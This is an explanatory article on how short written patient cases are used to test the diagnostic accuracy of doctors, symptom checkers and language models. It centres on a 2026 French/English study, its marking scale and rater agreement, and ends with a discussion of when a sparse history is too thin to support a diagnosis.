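# Testing diagnosis with short written patient cases: what early-encounter vignettes capture and what they omit

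## What is a diagnostic vignette, and why test with one?

A diagnostic vignette is a short written description of a patient, made or adapted for a test. Its authors fix the answer, called the expected diagnosis, before anyone takes the test. Researchers then give the text to a doctor, a symptom-checking app or a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), ask what is wrong with the patient, and score the reply against the expected diagnosis. An invented example:

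> A 74-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a headache over her right temple that began three weeks ago. Brushing her hair hurts. Her jaw aches when she chews and settles when she stops. Yesterday the sight in her right eye dimmed for a few minutes. She takes a tablet for high blood pressure. Her grandson has a cold.

The expected diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause permanent blindness if treatment comes late.

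Nearly everything in those lines is history, meaning what the patient reports about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances. From it, a doctor begins a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Giant cell arteritis belongs on the list here, and so might migraine, a disorder of the jaw joint, or a small clot that briefly blocked the blood supply to the eye. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how clinicians refine such a list as more information comes in. The doctor must also decide where and how soon the patient should be seen, which is called the disposition. This woman should see a hospital specialist today. The disposition can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong, as it would be if a doctor wrote "migraine" but sent her to hospital the same afternoon.

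The vignette describes an early encounter, the first contact between patient and clinician, before most tests. Nobody has yet felt the artery at her temple or drawn blood. Some test sets focus on this stage. For example, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues built 180 vignettes to approximate early outpatient and emergency visits in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026).

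### Exam questions, actors and medical records

The diagnostic vignettes discussed here end in an open question. A multiple-choice exam question could open with the same paragraph about this woman, but it would then list four or five diagnoses and have the candidate pick one. *Clinical Reasoning*, an overview of how medical teachers assess thinking, describes this format as selection from a restricted number of answers. The restriction helps the candidate, since someone who would never have thought of giant cell arteritis may still recognize the name on a list.

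A simulated patient is an actor or a language model that answers questions as a patient would. Howard Barrows developed the method in the 1960s, using trained people, to teach neurology, according to *Impact of Standardized Patient Programs on Pre-clinical Medical Students' Clinical Readiness*. An actor playing this woman might say only that her head hurts, and mention her jaw only if the doctor asked about chewing. A reader of the vignette learns about her jaw without having to ask. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested current models both ways in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In their fixed scripts, the model receives the decisive facts at set points whatever it does. In their adaptive runs, a second language model plays the patient and answers only what the first one asks.

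Usage of the term varies. *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India* uses the word "vignette" for an exercise in which an interviewer speaks as an imaginary patient and gives standard replies to the provider's questions. By the definitions above, that exercise is closer to a simulated patient.

Clinicians write a real medical record, unlike a vignette, while they care for the patient, mainly for themselves and the colleagues who take over. The record grows over hours or years and leaves out whatever nobody thought worth noting. Its diagnosis is the one the clinicians reached, which may be wrong.

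### How much of a diagnosis comes from the history

A test made mostly of history is worth giving only if the history contributes a good deal to diagnosis. The classic measurement of that contribution is *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Physicians at an English outpatient clinic filled in a form at set points during each new patient's visit. After reading the referral letter, the physician copied down the general practitioner's diagnosis. After taking the history, he wrote up to three diagnoses of his own and divided ten confidence points among them and a "don't know" entry. He did the same after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers compared the forms with the diagnosis in the case records. They left out 40 patients whose general practitioners had referred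 them with high blood pressure already diagnosed, which left 80.

In 66 of those 80 patients, the diagnosis made after the letter and the history agreed with the final one. The examination helped in seven more and laboratory tests in another seven. In eight patients, the history gave the physician almost nothing to go on. The examination led to a diagnosis in two of them and laboratory tests in one, while the other five still had no definite organic cause at the two-month review. Physicians were less accurate about disposition. After the history, they correctly predicted how the clinic would be managing the patient in 60 of the 80 cases.

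The figure of 66 in 80, or 82.5%, has since often been cited as the share of diagnoses that doctors can make from "the history alone". *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine*, a German review, repeats it in that form. But the physicians had read a referral letter first, and in 37 patients the referring practitioner's diagnosis remained unchanged. The final diagnosis also came from the same clinic, so the agreement partly reflects how seldom its doctors changed their minds.

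Studies in other clinics have produced broadly similar numbers. Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, traces the question back to Robert Platt, who in 1947 found that his diagnosis after the history was right or substantially right in 74 of 100 patients. Zander's later examples range from 56% of 630 patients in 1980 to 88% of 115 patients in a neuro-ophthalmology clinic in 2009. Zander's average is about 76%, but the clinics are so different that this figure does not describe any one of them. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* reports that examination and urgent laboratory tests did little to generate correct hypotheses and more to eliminate the alternatives.

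This evidence supports the use of vignettes in place of emergency visits less strongly than it seems to. Hampton and colleagues studied people with non-urgent complaints whom a general practitioner had already seen, and they warned against extrapolating to other situations, noting that physical signs may matter most in emergencies. The German review gives the same warning about patients who cannot speak for themselves and doctors who have no time. In all these studies, the physicians also took the history in person and could ask what they liked, rather than reading a written case.

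### From examining doctors to examining models

Written patient cases began as a way to examine doctors. In 1974 McGuire, in *The role of evaluation and examinations in Colleges of General Practice*, complained that conventional examinations mostly measured recall of fragments of information, which bore little relation to skill at interpreting data and solving problems. One of her remedies was the patient management problem. It opened with a few lines describing the complaint in words a patient or relative might use. The doctor chose what to do next from a list, then rubbed away an opaque coating on the answer sheet to uncover the result, such as a photograph of the X-ray they had ordered or, after a bad enough series of choices, a notice that the patient had died.

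These long branching cases had problems as tests. In *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) recount that experts disagreed about the best route through a case, and that a person's score on one case hardly predicted their score on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 (1 would be perfect agreement). *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* adds that experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors. When performance varies that much between cases, a stable score requires many of them, and examination time is limited, so examiners turned to shorter cases. Vignettes are therefore short at least as much because of the statistics of testing as because of any resemblance to a hurried clinic. According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, the short formats captured the doctor's decision but left the reasoning behind it largely unmeasured.

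Health researchers also began using vignettes to study practicing doctors because, as *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* explains, they cost less than actors or audits and present every physician with an identical scenario. Vignettes were later used to test software. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) compiled 45 vignettes and ran them through 23 free online symptom checkers, which take a user's symptoms and return possible diagnoses or advice on seeking care. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and a third could be managed at home. The programs put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in their first 20 suggestions in 58%. Their advice on where to seek care was right 57% of the time, and most of the errors were overly cautious.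 The systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that when the same group tested physicians on 43 vignettes, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases and in their top three in 84.3%, compared with 34% and 51.2% for the programs.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Ateev Mehrotra, Ruth Hailu and colleagues tested it on the same 45 cases. They counted an answer as correct if the expected diagnosis was among the first three, and Harvard Medical School reported a score of 87%. The appendix to their article, *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, prints every case in two versions. The original heart attack vignette describes a 64-year-old man with a day of chest pressure, sweating and breathlessness, and includes an electrocardiogram reading that makes the diagnosis almost explicit. For ChatGPT, the team rewrote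 the case in the first person and removed the electrocardiogram, as they did all laboratory and imaging results. These changes made the cases more like an early encounter, but also made the test harder than the one on which physicians scored 84.3%. That version of ChatGPT is now four years old, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, write that most later studies followed the 2015 procedure, some adding more vignettes, plainer wording or language models. They recommend at least 45 vignettes, the number used in 2015, because that is what one person can reasonably write and enter by hand. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence exists on the best set size.

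### The case for invented patients

Hospitals hold millions of records of real patients, but Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, give the main argument for testing on invented ones. Scoring a model against medical records means treating the recorded diagnosis as the truth, and sometimes it is false. The paper cites estimates that 5% of American outpatients receive a wrong diagnosis each year, and that primary care doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients with serious conditions. Records are also incomplete, and each diagnosis reflects the training and habits of whoever made it. On such a test, a model that repeated the clinicians' mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

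A vignette writer starts from a disease such as giant cell arteritis and describes what it does to people, which is easier than starting from a sore jaw and finding the disease. In work from Babylon Health, a London company with its own symptom checker, Richens and colleagues used 1,671 vignettes, each written by one doctor and checked for realism by several others. A separate group of 44 doctors then diagnosed at least 50 cases each. They could name as many conditions as they liked and averaged between two and three, but their lists included the expected diagnosis only 71.4% of the time. The company's best algorithm, which was not a language model, reached 77.3%. If the doctors' lists had been used as the answer key, more than a quarter of the key would have lacked the disease the vignette was written to describe.

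A vignette's writer, though, knows for certain only which disease she meant to describe. Whether the text points to that disease and no other is a matter of judgment, as Mehrotra's team conceded about their own 45 cases. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reused that set but dropped three cases because they lacked a distinct diagnosis to score against. Careful writing and checking can reduce this problem, but a wrong diagnosis in an old record is much harder to correct because the patient is no longer there to examine.

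Vignettes also make comparison easier. Two doctors in neighboring clinics see different patients, so the one with the lower success rate may have the harder cases. With vignettes, the case mix (the proportions of conditions and kinds of patient) is the same for everyone. It also stays the same over time, so *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up five years after the original audit, could again use 45 vignettes to test 22 symptom checkers for improvement. Reuse is riskier with language models because they learn from public text that may include the published cases.

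Invented patients also let a researcher change one detail of a case and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real patients. The researcher can delete the aching jaw from the opening example, make the woman 34, or add a daughter who thinks it is only stress. If the answers change consistently over repeated runs, the edit is the cause. Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues that used this method to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. When family or friends in the vignette played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift in the triage recommendation in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high, and most shifts went toward less urgent care. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but the whole interval is above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

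A study that waited for patients with dangerous and rare diseases might take years, whereas a vignette author can include as many such cases as the test requires. In the set that Richens and colleagues used, 581 of the 1,671 cases had a disease that was rare or very rare for the patient's age and sex. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* builds its vignettes from real cases reported to regulators because someone had misjudged their urgency. The symptom checker under test gave accurate advice in 91% of them. Wrong answers do the most harm in cases of that kind, but a random sample of ordinary visits would contain few of them.

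Because a wrong answer on a vignette harms nobody, a team can run an untried model on a thousand written emergencies overnight and count how many it would have sent home. No ethics committee would allow that test with real patients. Kopka and Feufel therefore give vignettes the role that preclinical work has in drug development. Researchers would use them to pick out promising tools, then study whether people make better decisions with those tools, and only then begin a clinical trial with patients.

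## How is an early-encounter vignette test built?

Bazoge and colleagues, at Nantes University Hospital in France, compared how well language models diagnose in French and in English. Most earlier comparisons between languages had used multiple-choice exams. The Nantes team instead wrote open-ended vignettes and an 18-point marking scale, tested five models, and published the results in May 2026. Their paper is a good example to follow because it describes most of the steps in detail and because the team designed the cases with the early encounter in mind.

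### Writing the cases

The team first chose the specialties, excluding purely surgical fields and technical ones such as radiology. This left 16, ranging from cardiovascular medicine to psychiatry. Most got about ten vignettes, but general practice got 32 because the two physicians who worked on the cases were general practitioners. The set covers medicine broadly, but its proportions have little to do with how often each kind of patient comes to a clinic.

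Physicians wrote some of the vignettes from scratch, following current medical guidelines. They adapted others from textbooks, lectures and training materials for junior doctors, rewording them partly to reduce the chance that a model had seen the same text in training. A third group used non-identifying details from real encounters. The three groups probably differ in difficulty, since a case written from a guideline will tend to match the guideline's description of the disease, while a real patient may not. Bazoge and colleagues do not report how many vignettes came from each source or how the models did on each, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

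The vignettes also include first-line test results when a doctor would normally have them. Mehrotra's team defined an early encounter more narrowly and removed all such results.

The team wrote all 180 vignettes in French. The two physicians independently translated them into English and compared their translations, so that a difference in scores would reflect the language rather than a change in the facts.

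### Fixing the answer

Physicians proposed the expected diagnosis for the cases written from scratch and those based on real patients, while the team took it from the source for the adapted cases. They accepted it "regardless of certainty", choosing the condition that was most relevant, most probable or most useful for deciding what to do next.

Their example is a critically ill patient whose expected diagnosis is septic shock, a life-threatening failure of the circulation caused by infection. They did not require the name of the microbe, which makes medical sense because doctors often cannot know it when they have to start treatment. In its *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine recommends giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour of recognizing septic shock, and narrowing the treatment once the laboratory has confirmed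 the microbe.

The expected diagnoses are therefore of three kinds. In 113 vignettes the diagnosis is etiological, naming the cause of the illness. In 54 it is syndromic, naming a recognizable pattern of illness that may have several causes. In the remaining 13 it is paraclinical, based on a test result such as low blood sodium.

Accepting a diagnosis regardless of certainty is practical, but it makes the test depend heavily on the judgment of the person who chose it. If a case leaves two conditions plausible, a model that picks the other one loses marks for what may be a reasonable answer. Kopka and Feufel recommend a more demanding procedure for testing symptom checkers, in which two panels of physicians rate each case independently and then discuss their disagreements until they reach consensus. Bazoge and colleagues describe no second panel. Kopka and Feufel's framework mainly concerns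 advice on where to seek care, but the same procedure would help here.

The physicians also wrote out the reasoning that led them to each diagnosis and labeled it with one of five types:

- In case recognition (57 vignettes), the doctor recognizes a familiar pattern. Many doctors would identify the woman with the sore temple and aching jaw this way.
- In forward chaining (55), the doctor works from the findings toward a diagnosis, applying medical rules one step at a time.
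- In hypothetico-deductive reasoning (37), the doctor starts with a few candidate diagnoses and tests each against the history, examination and results.
- In probabilistic reasoning (17), the doctor starts from how common a disease is among similar patients and adjusts that estimate for each finding.
- In algorithmic reasoning (14), the doctor follows a series of yes-or-no exclusions, much like a flowchart.

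Real reasoning often mixes these types, as the team acknowledges, so each label records only the predominant one. The label also describes how the physicians solved the case, and a model may reach the same diagnosis in a different way.

### One message and one reply

The researchers gave every model the same short prompt, followed by the vignette in the same message. They told the model to "act as a doctor taking a medical history from a patient" and to try its best to give its clinical reasoning and an accurate final diagnosis, each in its own labeled field.

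The role didn't match the task, because the model received the whole history at once and had nobody to question. A model that followed the instruction literally and responded with a question about jaw pain would have failed to supply the required diagnosis. The format also had no separate place for a confidence level or a note that the case contained too little information. A model could include either in its reasoning, but it still had to fill in the diagnosis.

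The team queried each model once per vignette in each language, with default settings, for a total of 1,800 replies. In August and September 2024, they ran OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and BioMistral-7B, a small model specialized in medicine. In July 2025, they added OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both designed to reason at length before answering. All five are now well behind the best models.

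A language model can reply differently to the same text, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests running every case several times. In a company-run study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) put Doctorina, a medical consultation system built on language models, through 150 simulated consultations twice. In 22 of them, its leading diagnosis was right on only one run. Some of these differences came from technical failures, and others may have come from the system asking different questions the second time. Its lead over the physicians in the study still hardly changed, at 25.0 percentage points on one run and 23.7 on the other.

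So an average over 180 vignettes is much steadier than the result for any single vignette. The Nantes averages are more reliable than the study's findings for small groups, such as the 14 algorithmic cases.

### The 18-point scale

Two general practitioners marked every reply without seeing each other's marks. They used six criteria, five for the reasoning and one for the diagnosis.

| Criterion | Maximum | What earns full marks | What earns less |
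|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | 5 | Complete and accurate reading of the case, with findings in order of importance | 4 if incomplete but sufficient for the diagnosis, or with some irrelevant elements; 3 if insufficient; 2 if the analysis leads to a wrong diagnosis; 1 for a mere paraphrase; 0 for invented content |
| External validity | 3 | Outside medical knowledge that is correct and useful, or no outside knowledge at all | 2 if partly correct or outdated; 1 if incorrect |
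| Differential diagnosis | 1 | Relevant alternatives in a sensible order, or a case that needs none | 0 if the expected alternatives are missing |
| Logical structure | 4 | Coherent reasoning toward the correct diagnosis | 3 if coherent but toward a wrong diagnosis; 2 if contradictory; 1 if the steps have no logical connection |
| Expression | 2 | No language errors | 1 if errors leave the meaning intact; 0 if they change it |
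| Final diagnosis | 3 | A match with the expected diagnosis | 2 if correct but incomplete; 1 if incorrect |

A missing reply gets zero on every criterion. Internal validity has the most points and covers interpretation as well as completeness. For example, the model should recognize a purplish skin lesion that does not fade under pressure as purpura, which is bleeding under the skin, and a temperature of 38.5°C as a fever.

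The final diagnosis accounts for only three of the 18 points, so a total score is a poor guide to how often a model was right. Going by the wording of the scale, a model that argues clearly for the wrong disease could still get 12 points, with 2 for internal validity, 3 for external validity, 1 for its differential, 3 for logical structure, 2 for expression and 1 for the incorrect diagnosis. The final-diagnosis marks are a better measure of accuracy.

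Models also get some points by default. A model that adds no outside medical knowledge gets all three points for external validity, and any model gets the differential point when the case calls for no alternative diagnoses. Bazoge and colleagues suspect that these rules inflated the scores of models that wrote very little, such as BioMistral-7B. A wrong diagnosis gets one point, compared with zero for no response, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

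The scale does not measure disposition, and the prompt included no request for advice about it. A model could correctly identify septic shock and suggest an appointment next week without losing a mark specifically for that advice.

### What the five models scored

| Model | Median score, English / French | Full marks for final diagnosis, English / French | Mean English advantage, in points | Agreement between raters (ICC), English / French |
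|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 18 / 18 | 85.8% / 86.4% | 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 / 16 | 78.1% / 76.1% | 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 17 / 16 | 77.8% / 71.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 17 / 16 | 68.1% / 63.3% | 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| BioMistral-7B | 9 / 8 | 26.4% / 20.6% | 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.84 |

The percentages are shares of ratings, and each reply was rated twice. In each language, o3 received full marks for the final diagnosis in about 86% of ratings. The remaining 14% or so includes correct but incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, so it is not the share of cases o3 misdiagnosed. No doctors took the test, so there is no human score to compare with these figures.

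Four models scored statistically significantly higher in English than in French, and the result held when the team averaged the two physicians' marks for each reply. The gaps were modest. The largest, for Llama-3.1-405B, was about 5% of the scale, and Llama was the only model with a significant gap on the final diagnosis alone. More of the difference was in the reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo, for instance, earned the differential-diagnosis point in 78.1% of ratings in English and 65.0% in French. A little of the difference came from language itself, because the physicians took marks off for language errors and for replies in English when they had asked for French.

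Bazoge and colleagues found no overall language effect for o3, and the 95% confidence interval for its English advantage runs from -0.12 to 0.27 points. This is good evidence that any average difference on this test was small, but weaker evidence that o3 reasons equally well in both languages. Nearly 59% of the ratings of its English replies were a perfect 18, and the test cannot detect that one answer is better when both get full marks. The paper lists this ceiling among its limitations. The ceiling would be a bigger problem with stronger models, so the current test is poorly suited to ranking the models of late 2026.

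### How far the two physicians agreed

The team measured agreement between the two raters with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares how much scores vary across replies with how much the raters differ on the same reply. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that knowing one rater's score barely helps predict the other's.

The mean ICC was 0.48, which Bazoge and colleagues call "fair" in one place and "moderate" in another. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives two common scales for interpreting ICCs, and 0.48 is fair on one and poor on the other. BioMistral-7B raises the mean considerably, because its replies varied so much in quality that the physicians could easily tell good from bad. The mean for the other four models is about 0.39.

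For o3, the ICC was only 0.22 in English and 0.15 in French, so the scores are of little use for telling its better replies from its worse ones. These low values don't necessarily reflect constant disagreement among the physicians, because the ICC tends to fall when nearly all scores are close to the maximum.

Agreement also depended on what the physicians were judging. Kappa, a similar measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.61 for the final diagnosis but only 0.12 for the differential. The team points out that the differential criterion was too crude. A single yes-or-no point could not distinguish a model that dismissed every alternative by citing a missing symptom from one that listed all possible diagnoses and ruled them out in turn. The two raters were also similar in age, training and interest in language models, and a neurologist or cardiologist might have marked the specialist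 cases differently.

A second study from the same month, *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), compared English with Polish and found very different agreement. The researchers started with 40 vignettes they had written from real patient cases and 14 from an earlier trial. Three physicians flagged cases that seemed too simple or too rare and complex, and agreed on a final set of 30. Professional translators then prepared matching versions and used back-translation to check that the meaning was preserved.

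Their 24-point rubric was more specific. Each model had to propose three diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it could earn one point for plausibility and two each for the findings in favor, the findings against and the tests needed to confirm it. The last three points were for the final diagnosis and whether the patient needed hospital admission. Physicians had prepared a list of acceptable diagnoses, relevant findings and necessary tests for every case. The intraclass correlation coefficient between the two main raters was 0.972.

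Those prepared lists probably explain part of the difference from Nantes, where the physicians had to apply general descriptions such as "coherent reasoning" to every reply. The Polish study's scores were also more spread out, which makes a high ICC easier to obtain. The two explanations are hard to separate unless both pairs of raters mark the same replies.

The studies broadly agree on language. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested, GPT-5, averaged almost the same score in English (19.23 points) and Polish (19.25). But with only 30 cases, the confidence interval includes differences of about two points in either direction. Four weaker models did clearly better in English, by 2.78 to 6.73 points. The largest gap, for Qwen2.5, is 28% of the scale, far more than any in the Nantes study. Polish may be harder than French for these models, though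 the two studies also used different models, cases and scales.

The Polish team kept its vignettes private so that future models could not be trained on them. The Nantes team released all 180 of its vignettes, with the physicians' reasoning and the scores, as a dataset called DiagTrace. Outsiders can therefore check the Nantes cases, though newer models may already have been trained on them.

### Sparse histories with nothing essential missing

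Bazoge and colleagues say they used short cases because doctors usually ask a narrow set of focused questions early in an encounter, and the resulting histories may be "sparse, incomplete, or occasionally contain irrelevant details". But they also state in the same paragraph that each vignette "contained all information necessary" to establish its expected diagnosis.

These statements are compatible if "sparse" means only that a history has few details. A short history can still be sufficient to settle the diagnosis. The invented woman with giant cell arteritis has a sparse history, but her age, aching jaw and dimmed sight point strongly to that disease. Her scalp tenderness helps, and her grandson's cold is irrelevant. If she never mentioned her jaw or her sight, the history would still be sparse, but it would describe an older woman with a three-week headache who finds it painful to brush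 her hair. A doctor should still worry about giant cell arteritis, but would have much less reason to settle on it.

Patients often begin with something like the second version, and the doctor has to find out the rest. The team describes its test as containing only cases like the first. The vignettes can leave out details found in a full record, but not those the diagnosis depends on. In effect, somebody has already asked the right questions and written down the answers. Kopka and Feufel similarly criticize symptom-checker vignettes because clinicians mostly write them afterward, with information the app's user would not have had.

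The phrase "regardless of certainty" means that some expected diagnoses may be only the most probable ones. Their vignettes would then contain enough information for a good guess but not enough to be sure. This most likely applies to the 17 probabilistic cases, because the team describes probabilistic reasoning as particularly suited to uncertainty. But the team did not grade how certain each expected diagnosis was, so no one can tell from the scores whether the models were suitably cautious in the doubtful cases.

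Hospital records give a rough idea of how unusual it is for every case to contain enough information to support its diagnosis. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission and kept only the information recorded by the time of admission. A language model then checked each of the 242,729 diagnoses recorded for those visits against that information, and judged 32.7% fully supported, 37.0% partly supported and 30.4% unsupported.

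The comparison with Nantes can only be loose. Li and colleagues counted a diagnosis as fully supported only if a test result, scan report, heart tracing or vital sign directly backed it up, so a diagnosis that a doctor could make from the history alone would not qualify. Many patients also had more than one recorded diagnosis. Still, the records available at admission often left the diagnosis open, even though these patients had typically spent more than four hours in the emergency department, well beyond a first conversation.

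The Nantes team had good reason to avoid cases with too little information, which have no single correct diagnosis to mark answers against. To compare languages, the team needed to mark answers the same way in French and English. Both versions of a vignette contain the same facts, so including enough information for a diagnosis doesn't undermine the comparison.

This design limits what we can conclude from the scores about early encounters. When o3 gets full marks, it shows that it can take a short case containing the decisive facts, name the condition and defend the choice. We don't know whether it would have noticed if one of those facts were missing, because the team included no such cases. The effect of irrelevant details is also unknown. The physicians could take off marks when a model dwelt on them, but the team did not write each case both with and without them, so their effect can't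 be measured by comparison.

The test also cannot show whether a model would ask the right questions, despite the wording of the prompt. Nkansah and colleagues had newer models ask the questions in simulated Polish consultations. The leading diagnosis matched the expected one in 66.7% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 70.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 78.7% for Kimi K3. These figures are lower than o3's 86% in Nantes, but the cases and the marking were different, so the gap does not measure how much harder it is to take a history than to read one.

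A fairer test of the effect of missing information would give models both the original and a shortened version of each of the 180 published vignettes, with the detail that the diagnosis depends on deleted from the shortened one. The scoring would also have to change, because "I can't tell yet" might be the best available answer to the shortened case.

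## When is a sparse history too sparse to diagnose?

People call a history "sparse" in at least four different situations, and only some of them prevent a diagnosis.

Some histories are short but sufficient, as the Nantes team intended its vignettes to be. For example, most doctors could diagnose shingles if told only that a 68-year-old man has had burning pain in a strip around the left side of his chest for three days and that a line of blisters appeared along it this morning.

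Sometimes a history lacks a detail that a doctor would expect but that would not change the diagnosis. Suppose nobody recorded whether the man with the blisters has a fever. Shingles is the likely diagnosis either way.

In other cases the missing detail decides the diagnosis. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) describes a 42-year-old nonsmoker who has had a dry cough for six months. Acid reflux, asthma and mucus dripping from the nose could all explain it, and several weeks of tests and trial treatments barely narrow the list. Then her doctor asks when the cough varies, and she mentions exercise and cold air, which she had never connected with it. Her answer makes asthma much more likely, and a breathing test confirms it. A vignette that ended before that question would omit the most important detail.

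A history can be ambiguous even when it is complete. A teacher has had a fever, aching muscles and a dry cough since yesterday, and both influenza and COVID-19 are going round her school. Her doctor could ask about everything and still need a swab to find out which virus she has.

Physicians made a similar distinction when they labeled conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health questions. They tagged uncertainty as reducible if context was missing or the wording was unclear, and as irreducible if the medical question was truly ambiguous. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used these tags to examine how often physicians disagreed about whether a model's reply met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, compared with 13.4% of those with only irreducible uncertainty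 and 13.2% of those with none. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the conversations may differ in other ways, so adding the missing facts might not reduce disagreement.

### Coverage and determinability

Coverage, the simplest measure of how much a history leaves out, counts how many of the details a doctor would expect are present. A case is determinable, whatever its coverage, if no missing detail could change the conclusion.

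In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) separate the two ideas using clinical scores, which reduce the question to arithmetic. One of their examples is CHADS2, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

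| What the text contains | Coverage | Possible total | Could the missing facts change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, with heart failure | 2 of 5 items | 2 to 6 | No, the risk is already high |
| High blood pressure, but no heart failure or diabetes | 3 of 5 items | 1 to 4 | Yes |

The 80-year-old's case has lower coverage, but it is still determinable. A doctor can check any case by calculating the total twice, first with every missing item at its lowest possible value and then with every missing item at its highest. If both totals are on the same side of the threshold, the missing items can't change the result.

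*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that also tests language models on such cases, stresses that the check must include unlikely values. A past stroke would put the patient with high blood pressure in the high-risk group, and the text doesn't rule one out. A reader can't assume the patient has never had a stroke just because most people haven't.

Diagnosis from a history has no such arithmetic, and taken literally, the definition would make almost no diagnosis determinable. The man with the blisters, for example, might add that he spent the weekend clearing poison ivy with his shirt off. A usable definition has to account for how likely such an answer is and how far it would shift the odds. It also has to specify which conclusion is at stake. The teacher's doctor can easily determine that she should not be at school today, even though he or she cannot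 determine which virus the teacher has.

### Bayes' rule and a painful calf

Bayes' rule is the standard method for calculating how much a new fact should change the odds. The doctor starts with how common each possible condition is among patients like this one, then multiplies each figure by the share of people with that condition who would report the new fact. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the updated chances. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, point out that doctors already consider how common a disease is and how well the findings fit it, but they do this intuitively and often with serious bias, whereas the rule makes every assumption explicit.

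In an invented example, a clinic sees 100 women with pain in one calf. Seventy have a strained muscle, twenty have a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg that can break off and travel to the lungs), and ten have a ruptured cyst behind the knee. Recent long travel combined with current use of hormonal contraception occurs in 10% of the women with a strain, 40% of those with a thrombosis and 10% of those with a cyst.

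| | Strain | Thrombosis | Ruptured cyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Report travel and contraception | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Do not report both | 63 | 12 | 9 | 84 |

Of the 16 women who report both, eight have a thrombosis, so its probability rises from 20% to 50%, while the probability of a strain falls from 70% to about 44%. Among the other 84 women, the probability of a strain rises slightly to 75%, and that of a thrombosis falls to about 14%.

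These percentages are made up, but the link between travel, contraception and clots is real. In *Travel-Related Venous Thrombosis*, Cannegieter, Doggen and colleagues (2006) compared 1,906 Dutch patients who had just had their first clot with a control group made up mostly of the patients' partners. Traveling for at least four hours in the previous eight weeks roughly doubled the odds of a clot. The researchers estimated that women who had traveled and also used oral contraceptives had more than 20 times the odds of women who had done neither. This estimate is indirect because most of the women's partners were men, so the team could not compare women directly and instead combined its own data with an earlier estimate of the effect of contraceptives.

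If nobody asks about travel and contraception, the 100 histories give a model no way to tell the women apart. Its best strategy is to answer "strain" every time, which is right for 70 of them. If the doctor does ask, the best answer for the 16 women who report both becomes "thrombosis", which is right for eight. "Strain" is still the best answer for the other 84, and it is right for 63. Asking therefore raises the best achievable top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first answer is correct, from 70% to 71%.

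### What the question is worth

Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, calls this kind of increase a question's probability gain. The measure treats all correct answers as equally good and all mistakes as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for a painful calf. Someone who always answers "strain" misses all 20 clots. Asking the question puts "thrombosis" first for eight of those women, but it also mislabels seven strains, and a cyst that would have been mislabeled anyway. The total number of correct diagnoses therefore rises by only one.

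The question can change both the label and a woman's care. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's National Health Service, recommends estimating the probability of a thrombosis with a points system called the Wells score. It recommends an ultrasound scan first for patients with two or more points, and a D-dimer test first for those with fewer. The D-dimer test detects a substance that clots release into the blood as they break down.

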